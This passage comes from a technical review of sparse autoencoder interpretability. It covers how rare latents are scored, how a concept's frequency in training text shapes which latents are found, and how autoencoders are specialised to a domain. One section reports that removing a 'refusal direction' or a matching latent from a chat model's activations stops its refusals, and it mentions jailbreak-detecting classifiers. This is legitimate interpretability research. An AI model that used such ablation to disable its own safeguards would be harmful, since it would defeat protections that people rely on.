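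The evidence on very rare latents is limited and less favourable. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the ultra-rare latents they examined. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different starting weights, the average detection score was 0.72, but most latents without a close counterpart in the other SAE had low or average scores. Rare latents are less likely to have a counterpart, so some may be hard to explain because training failed rather than because they represent a rare concept.

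### Why a balanced test hides false alarms

Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and its description matches all of those tokens but also one in 1,000 of the others. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating tokens, the description is 99.95% accurate. In a million tokens of natural text, however, it matches 10 tokens that activate the latent and about 1,000 that don't, so only about 1% of its matches are correct.

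In general, if the latent has firing frequency q and the description catches a share r of its firings and wrongly flags a share f of other tokens, then the share of flagged tokens that are right (the precision) is

rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

With r = 1 and f = 0.001, the balanced test gives the same accuracy at every firing frequency, but precision in natural text varies enormously:

| Latent fires once in | Accuracy on a balanced test | Flagged tokens that are right in natural text |
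|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 99.95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99.95% | 1% |
| 12 million | 99.95% | 0.008% |

The usual tests are also too small to reveal the problem. At a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000, a sample of 100 random non-activating tokens has a 90% chance of containing no false alarms. If a latent fires once in 100,000 tokens, its explanation needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for half of the flagged tokens to be right. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 non-activating tokens without a false alarm.

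A different metric helps only if the test keeps natural frequencies. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether metrics could distinguish a perfect description from an overly generic one. For units that rarely fire, F1 could, but accuracy, recall and balanced accuracy could not. Even F1 can be close to 1 on a balanced test, though, as in the earlier example of a rare element. Quirke and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy because latents are inactive most of the time, but they still tested 50 activating passages against 50 others. A description of one latent, about the verb "search" and its variants, got perfect scores even though the latent didn't fire on "Search" in a book title in one of its activating passages.

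False alarms have practical consequences. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced the encoder of a transcoder for one component of Pythia-160M with a language model that predicted each latent's activation from its description. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. Even if the predictor correctly rejected 99% of inactive latents, it would flag over 300 by mistake on each token. It actually rejected only about 80%, which implies about 6,500 false alarms per token. Even after Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be, Pythia did about as badly as when they replaced the component's output with zeros.

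The average latent in that transcoder fired about once in 1,000 tokens, so rarer latents could fare worse. But the false-alarm rate also depends on the description. A description that names an obscure mineral will cause few false alarms, because hardly any text mentions that mineral. The problem is greatest when a rare latent responds to a special case of something common, such as the unit described earlier, which fires on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop". A hundred random passages may not include the word "stop", so a description that leaves out the restriction to those phrases can still score well.

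Testing only on random text isn't a practical alternative. Cunningham and colleagues found that simulation scores were much lower on random passages alone than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. They note that random-only scoring probably underrates sparse latents, which seldom fire in such a sample. If a latent fires once in 100,000 tokens, 20 random passages of 64 tokens have about a 1% chance of containing an activation.

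A better test would look for false alarms where they are likely. In a blog post about the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI suggests taking counterexamples from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions. It also had a language model write ten sentences from each description and checked whether they activated the latent. Many descriptions failed this test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent that proposes competing descriptions and tests them on prompts designed to distinguish between them. The resulting descriptions were better than ones written in a single attempt. Generating text is especially useful for rare latents because researchers don't have to wait for the concept to appear.

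### Descriptions built from the strongest examples

Researchers' choice of examples can create the opposite bias, making descriptions too narrow. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions based only on the strongest activations were better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the weaker activations. These descriptions had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

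One latent fired most strongly on "buffer" in the sense of something that separates or protects, but also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. A description based on the strongest examples mentioned only buffers and had a detection score of 0.74. A description based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths included the other words and scored 0.93. A latent that responds to a single word in a single sense wouldn't have this problem, because its weak and strong examples look alike.

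This bias should therefore harm frequent latents most. In 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 100 fires 100,000 times, so its 40 strongest examples are the top 0.04% of its activations. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about 100 times, so its 40 strongest examples are 40% of its activations and probably more representative.

Including weak examples can also make the model's description worse. For a latent that fired on descriptions of food, often leftovers, the model wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles when given examples from the full range of activation strengths, and this description had a detection score of 0.54. When given the strongest examples, it wrote a description about food that scored 0.89. A low score may therefore only mean that the description was bad.

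*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by skipping the description. In its "intruder" test, a person or a language model sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. On 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model, people were right 65% of the time on average and 78% with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Each trial needs only four activating passages, so the method could also work for fairly rare latents.

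### Clearer when frequent, or clearer when rare?

Studies of other kinds of model seem to disagree about the effect of frequency. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on CLIP, a model that links images with text. They measured each latent's clarity, or how similar its 20 most strongly activating images looked. Latents that fired more often tended to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparser latents are more interpretable. Clarity correlated more strongly with activation strength (0.75 in their main analysis) than with firing frequency.

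*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports nearly the reverse for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. In a band of frequently firing latents, "almost no latent is crisply interpretable". Only 17 of 141 latents from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, passed an intruder test, so most of the rarer latents weren't clearly interpretable either.

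The two studies cover very different firing frequencies. Dreyer and colleagues allowed 64 of 30,000 latents to be active per image, so the average latent fired on about one image in 470. The Boltz-1 SAE had 256 of 2,048 latents active per amino acid, so the average latent fired on one amino acid in eight. Proteins are built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, which make up 5% of the total each on average, so a latent that fires on an eighth of all amino acids usually has to respond to several kinds.

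Such a latent would probably fail Jedryszek and Crook's test even if it had a clear meaning, because the language model judge relied mostly on the kind of amino acid. The judge was right 34% of the time, compared with 36% for a simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the genuine examples, the judge was right only 15% of the time, compared with 35% in other trials on the same latents. This is direct evidence that harder counterexamples can sharply lower a score.

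The CLIP test may favour frequent latents for a different reason. If a latent fires on only 20 images, the test uses all of them, including the weakest, whereas for a latent that fires on 10,000 it uses only the top 0.2%. Since strong activations tend to be clearer, a frequent latent could look clearer even if most of its firings make no more sense than a rare latent's. Using the strongest examples therefore helps frequent latents when a test measures how similar those examples look, but hurts them when a description must also cover weaker ones.

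Both results could also be true if latents are easiest to interpret at medium frequencies. Very rare latents may have had too few training examples, while very frequent ones may combine several things or track something that short examples don't show. This would fit with Quirke and colleagues' finding that their most frequent latents scored low, and Bricken and colleagues' finding of ultra-rare latents they couldn't interpret. Testing it would require one scoring method and latents from a single SAE, sampled evenly across the full range of firing frequencies.

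### Does a high score show that an SAE recovered a rare concept?

An accurate description of a latent can still reveal little about what the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

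The likely explanation is that even a random network preserves some information about its input. Each token has a fixed input vector, so it produces related activations whenever it occurs, and an SAE can learn to detect it. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Latents from the random models also tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, whatever the layer, while latents from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

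A high score for a latent described as "the element plutonium" might therefore show only that the SAE detects the word "plutonium". An SAE could learn that from a model that has learned nothing about chemistry. The same doubt applies to the Sonnet measurement, because all of its concepts had one-word names. The partly frozen SAEs described earlier scored well without full training, and Heap and colleagues' results show that the language model may not need training either.

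A high score is still reasonable evidence that a latent responds consistently to something a person can describe. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a trained SAE, but only 0.55 for one left at its random starting weights. Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, so their result doesn't show that any particular latent is only a word detector.

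To show that a latent represents a rare concept, researchers would need to check that it also fires on synonyms, other languages and descriptions that don't use the name. They would also need to check that it doesn't fire when the same word means something else. For example, a latent for the metal lead shouldn't fire on the verb "lead". Repeating the Sonnet measurement on a copy of the model with random weights would provide a baseline. If an SAE trained on that copy had latents for nearly as many elements and vegetables, the frequency threshold would mostly reflect how often their names occur rather than what the model had learned about them.

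## Which frequency matters: the language model's training text or the autoencoder's?

The Sonnet SAEs were trained on text much like Sonnet's own, so we can't tell from the Sonnet measurement whether a missing concept was too rare for the language model to store or too rare for the SAE to find. In experiments that change only the SAE's training text, SAEs trained on specialised text find concepts that general SAEs miss in the same model, so the SAE's text matters a great deal. Researchers could also use open models to count concepts in the language model's training text, but no published study appears to have compared such counts with the latents an SAE learns.

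### Why one count can't separate the two effects

Let p_LM be a concept's frequency in the language model's training text and p_SAE its frequency in the SAE's. A concept gets a latent only if the model stores it and the SAE then finds it:

P(latent) = P(stored) × P(found, if stored)

Suppose that p_LM and p_SAE are equal and that half of the concepts at some frequency have latents. The language model might store all the concepts at that frequency and the SAE find only half of them, or the model might store only half and the SAE find every one it stores. A larger SAE or different SAE training text would help only in the first case.

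Comparing SAEs of different sizes, as in the Sonnet measurement, removes some of the ambiguity, but not for concepts missing from even the largest SAE.

The language model's training text could also affect how easily an SAE finds a stored concept. In the allocation model described earlier, a stronger feature can get a latent at a lower frequency. If more mentions in the training text make the language model represent a concept more strongly, a high p_LM could partly make up for a low p_SAE.

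*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar uncertainty in research that doesn't use SAEs. Models might have more linear representations of common concepts, or researchers might find those representations more easily.

### Should latents describe the model or the text?

Some researchers think an SAE's dependence on its training text is a problem in itself. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a model's true features should be a property of its weights, and that researchers should be able to recognise them without the full dataset. Toy models meet this standard because a researcher can read each feature's direction from the weights.

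*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. In its simplest example, a model takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. If every input lies on a complicated curve, the activations will reflect that curve, and an SAE could learn latents for parts of it. Those latents would describe the data accurately, but no computation in the model would use the curve. SAEs trained on random transformers show a similar problem in practice, since their latents can have accurate descriptions although the model has learned nothing.

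A comment on the post defends the use of data. The same weights might be safe for one problem and unsafe for another, so a researcher can't determine from the weights alone what a classifier's two categories mean.

The two sides disagree less about missing latents. If a mineral never appears in an SAE's training text, the SAE will lack a latent for it, but its other latents may still describe the model correctly. A latent that exists only because its concept is common in the SAE's text is a more serious problem, because it could lead researchers to attribute a concept to a model that doesn't use it. So when new text produces new latents, researchers also need to check that those latents affect what the model does.

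### A chat model's refusals

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model that refuses harmful requests, included such a check. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as the "refusal direction". Earlier work had shown that removing this kind of direction from a model's activations stops most refusals.

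The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the chat model's activations from the same layer, using 400 million tokens. They put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so the format alone can't explain the difference between the SAEs.

The chat-trained SAE's best latent alone reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. Removing that latent's direction from the model's activations stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself, so the latent describes something the model uses. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, often firing on words such as "bomb".

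The researchers think harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm, so the Pile SAE learned the broader concept. This explanation is consistent with the frequency threshold, but they did not count harmful instructions in either corpus. A stronger test would be to train SAEs on the Pile with increasing amounts of chat data added and find the frequency at which a refusal latent appears.

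Two more SAEs used activations from the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile. For this direction, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than the model version. The comparison used one small model and one SAE per condition, so random differences between training runs could have affected the result.

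Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Linear classifiers trained on the full activations were almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak, so the model clearly stored the information. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents worked on familiar jailbreaks but did worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, which suggests that the concept's rarity in the SAE's training text was not the only problem.

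### Retrieving text about one subject

Chat data is easy to obtain, but many subjects have no ready-made collection, so Muhamed and colleagues retrieved suitable passages from a general corpus. For their physics SAE, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. Searching by similarity of meaning gave better results than searching by shared words, which did especially badly when they tested the SAE on physics instructions instead of papers. Ranking passages by their estimated effect on the SAE's training improved the results only slightly.

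They also changed the loss, because an SAE trained on physics text still favours common physics concepts. An ordinary loss is the average over the B examples in a batch. The "tilted" loss replaces this average with

(1/t) log[(e^(tL_1) + e^(tL_2) + … + e^(tL_B)) / B],

where L_i is the loss on example i. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose that a batch has 99 common tokens with a loss of 1 each and one rare term with a loss of 6. In ordinary training, each token has 1% of the influence on the next update. At t = 1, the rare term has 60%.

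The tilted loss increased the share of rare physics tokens that the latents covered, and larger values of t increased it more. In an SAE with only 64 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, it lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The loss gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, which may be a rare concept but could also be unusual formatting or noise, so it doesn't measure rarity directly.

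A test on biographies shows that a specialised SAE can be useful, though the headline result is larger than the final benefit. Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead. They removed SAE latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its accuracy for the group on which it did worst:

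| SAE | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%. With the full dictionary, the specialised SAE's advantage fell from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5 after retraining. It stayed large with the smaller dictionary, where one would expect a general SAE to lack the most relevant latents.

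This test helps separate the effects of the two frequencies because the SAEs' training text changed while the language model stayed the same. The model was Pythia-70M, trained on the Pile. The general SAEs were also trained on the Pile, and the specialised ones were trained further on 8 million tokens retrieved from it. Any improvement must therefore come from information that the model already stored and the general SAEs had represented less well.

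### Do specialised SAEs learn new latents?

Training an SAE on more text about a subject doesn't necessarily produce latents for that subject. *Domain specific SAEs* compares three methods on school and college textbooks, using activations from Gemma 2B. One continues training a general SAE on the textbooks, another trains a small SAE on them from scratch, and the third keeps the general SAE fixed and trains a small SAE to predict its reconstruction error.

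Continued training preserved the language model's predictions slightly better than the error-based method did, but it hardly changed the encoder directions, so the latents fired on the same text as before and their strongest examples led to the same descriptions. The decoder directions changed somewhat more. Muhamed and colleagues also continued training a general SAE for Gemma-2b, but their rare-token test used only decoder directions, so the improvement may not mean that any latent had learned to detect a rare concept. Changes to the decoder can't fully explain the results of the biography test, though, because the specialised SAEs activated 908 latents above a low threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones.

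The SAE trained on reconstruction errors learned latents that fired less often on general web text and had less in common with the old ones. Two people who rated latents without knowing which SAE they came from judged this SAE's latents more specific to mathematics or biology than those of the SAE trained from scratch. One latent fired on statements about associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and never fired in the sample of web text. If the frequency threshold holds, a general SAE will miss latents like this one.

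O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis, while the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and for forms of "get". The format of the text could account for more of the gain than these examples suggest. O'Neill and colleagues converted all their sources to a uniform layout, which is easier to reconstruct than varied web pages, and the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on that layout. The latents listed are selected examples, so they don't show what share of either dictionary is medical.

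### What specialised SAEs lose elsewhere

If an SAE has a fixed number of latents, more room for one subject should mean less for others. In the refusal experiment, each SAE was better on its own kind of text:

| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE also used more active latents on the unfamiliar text, so the true difference at equal sparsity is probably larger.

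Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured the loss for several ways of adapting an SAE. They started with an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B trained on educational web pages, then used a billion tokens from each new subject. For United Nations debates, the shares of variance explained were:

| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.695 |
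| Continue training every latent | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Add 1,024 latents and train only those | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Train a separate SAE with 1,024 latents on the errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Continued training gave the best reconstruction of the debates but made reconstruction of general text much worse, and L0 on general text rose from 50 to 81. In the textbook experiment, by contrast, continued training hardly changed the encoder, perhaps because that experiment used at most 10 million tokens. The two methods that left the old latents unchanged did almost equally well, so preserving those latents seems to matter more than training on the errors.

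Separate SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates could also be used together. With all three attached, the share of variance explained on general text fell only to 0.715. These averages could still change little even if latents for many rare concepts were lost.

### Text that the model writes itself

Another option is to train the SAE on text that the language model generates. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the start-of-text marker, let them write freely, and collected about 100 million tokens per model in most cases. If a model has learned its training text well, concepts should appear in its output about as often as they did in that text. Training an SAE on this output could therefore bring p_SAE close to p_LM even when a developer keeps the training text secret. But a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would occur only about eight times in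 a 100-million-token sample, which may be too few for an SAE to learn it.

Cho, Oh and colleagues measured how many latents two SAEs shared when only their starting weights differed. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, and between 13% and 22% with three collections of instructions, a kind of text unfamiliar to this model. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the three collections gave almost the same result as the model's own text. Across five other models, ordinary web text did better than the model's own text in nine of ten comparisons. Training on unfamiliar text may therefore make latents less stable, but the model's own text has no clear advantage over web text.

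They also looked for "fake features", defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. For five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these. This definition would also include dense latents that track real signals, such as a token's position, so it isn't a reliable test of whether a latent describes the text instead of the model.

The text an SAE is trained on affects which latents it learns, even after allowing for random starting weights. In one set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, about 55% of latents had a close match when only the starting weights differed. This fell to 24% between SAEs trained on OpenWebText and on another web collection, and to 15% between SAEs trained on OpenWebText and on simple children's stories. Peng and colleagues likewise found that SAEs for text embeddings shared only some of their latents when trained on different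 data mixtures.

### What exact counts would add

None of these experiments measures p_LM for the concepts it studies. Measuring it isn't possible for most models, because their developers don't publish the training text. But Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, and the OLMo models on Dolma, and both datasets are public. Researchers can count how often a concept appears in the model's training data, then train an SAE on text where the concept is more or less common.

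The counts at the frequency threshold would be large. The Pile contains roughly 383 billion tokens, and Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma. If the Sonnet rule held for SAEs on these models, a concept with an even chance of getting a latent would have about this many mentions:

| Alive latents in the SAE | Threshold | Mentions in the Pile | Mentions in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
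| 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 tokens | 24 million | 125 million |
| 131,000 | 1 in 131,000 | 2.9 million | 15 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 383,000 | 2 million |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 32,000 | 167,000 |

A missing latent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concept appeared only a few times in the language model's training text. Most SAEs for Pythia have far fewer than a million latents, so they could miss concepts that appeared hundreds of thousands of times in that text.

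Merullo and colleagues provide a rough idea of how many examples a model needs. For each relation they studied, such as the one between a country and its capital, they tested whether a single linear function could turn the model's activation for the subject ("France") into the one that produces the answer ("Paris"). They used this function to edit the subject's activation and checked whether the model gave the intended new answer. On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the subjects and answers in a relation appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances per pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

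These numbers are far below 32,000, but they measure something different. They are counts of how often two names appear in the same stretch of training text, and they concern a linear relation between two concepts rather than a direction for one. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations. Still, a model that can link two concepts after a few thousand joint appearances has probably learned something about each of them.

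The two thresholds also depend on different quantities. The language model's depended on the number of joint appearances, regardless of when in training they occurred, while the Sonnet rule for SAEs depends on the concept's share of tokens. A thousand appearances amount to one per 41 million tokens at the earliest OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues tested, but one per 2 billion after 2 trillion tokens of training. If both patterns hold more widely, training a language model on more text of the same kind would let it store rarer concepts, while an SAE of fixed size would keep the same threshold. The gap between what the model stores and what the SAE finds would then grow.

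A language model can also learn facts without representing them in a simple linear form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Edits with the linear function succeeded for only 44% of these pairs. An SAE might miss such facts because of how the model represents them, rather than because the SAE's training text mentions them too rarely.

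Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often a term appeared in a model's training text from how well these linear functions worked. A method fitted on OLMo estimated the counts of 65% of answers in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten. This might help with models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. But using these estimates to test whether frequency leads a model to form linear representations would be circular, because the method infers frequency from those representations.

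### Chat models have more than one training text

A concept's p_LM can differ between the stages of a chat model's training, because developers first train the model on a huge general corpus and then on a much smaller set of example conversations. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in which a model denies being conscious. They were nearly absent from the general training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 but common in the conversations used to train OLMo 2 as an assistant. Those conversations contained about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in general training.

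Suppose a phrase appears once in 10,000 tokens of the conversations and never in the general text. It occurs 60,000 times in the full training text, or about once in 67 million tokens. By the Sonnet rule, an SAE trained on a proportional mixture of the two would need about 67 million alive latents for an even chance of finding it, while an SAE trained only on the conversations would need about 10,000. A similar difference in frequency may explain why refusal was hard to find with an SAE trained on the Pile.

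*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports experiments that keep the SAE's training text fixed and change the model. SAEs trained on a base model worked almost as well on the corresponding chat model, and vice versa, except on a few tokens with unusually large activations. All the SAEs were trained on the Pile, and these tests also used text from it. The result shows that chat training hardly changes how a model represents web text, but it provides little evidence about concepts that appear mainly in conversations.

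### An experiment that would separate the two frequencies

A decisive experiment would vary a concept's frequency in the language model's training text (p_LM) independently of its frequency in the autoencoder's (p_SAE). The experiment could use Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, and 200 concepts such as minerals, foods and small cities. Half the concepts should appear about once in 100,000 tokens of the Pile (3.8 million times in total), and half about once in 10 million (38,000 times). The counts should include each concept's alternative names and exclude uses of those names with other meanings.

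Next, build two SAE training corpora of 2 billion tokens each. In the first, a random half of each group appears once in 100,000 tokens and the other half once in 10 million, which gives 20,000 or 200 mentions per concept. In the second corpus, the halves swap. Adding or removing passages from the Pile would achieve this, and even the rare group has enough passages to avoid repetition. An SAE with a million alive latents has a predicted threshold midway between the two levels, at one in a million tokens. The possible explanations then predict different results:

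| Frequency in the model's text | Frequency in the SAE's text | Only the SAE's text matters | Only the model's text matters | Both must be high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Latent | Latent | Latent |
| High | Low | No latent | Latent | No latent |
| Low | High | Latent | No latent | No latent |
| Low | Low | No latent | No latent | No latent |

Every concept appears at both levels of SAE frequency, so differences between concepts, such as how many meanings a word has, can't explain why a concept's latent changes between levels. Each condition needs several SAEs with different starting weights, since Paulo and Belrose found that changing the starting weights alone can change most of the latents. Researchers should also train a linear classifier for each concept. If the classifier detects the concept in descriptions that don't name it but no latent does, the model stores the concept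 and the SAE has missed it.

The SAE's text may well determine the result at these levels, because 38,000 mentions are probably enough for the model to learn a concept. The experiment would need concepts with a few hundred mentions or none to find where the model's text becomes the limit. The Pile doesn't contain enough text about such concepts to train the SAE on, and repeating the same passages could teach the SAE the passages rather than the concept. Newer text would solve this problem, since it often mentions products, people and events more recent than the Pile. An SAE might still learn a latent for an unfamiliar name as a string of tokens, so the test should again use descriptions without the name.

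Raising a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text increases both its share of the text and the number of examples the SAE sees, and these effects also need separating. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varies only the amount of SAE training text. It reports that 5 million tokens are enough to recover much of the behaviour of an SAE trained on 500 million, but that learning reproducible latents takes more. In the experiment on Pythia, a concept that appears once per 100,000 tokens would have 2,000 mentions after 200 million tokens of training, and a concept that appears once per million tokens would have 2,000 after 2 billion. If the SAE learned a latent for the first concept but not the second, a concept's share of the text would matter as well as the number of examples.

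An easier version could use existing counts from Merullo and colleagues, who counted about 10,000 names throughout OLMo's training and examined eight checkpoints. Training an SAE on each checkpoint with the same text would hold p_SAE fixed while the number of times the model had seen each name increased. Because the model also improves in other ways between checkpoints, the most useful comparison would be within a checkpoint, between names that are equally common in the SAE's text but that the model has seen different numbers of times.
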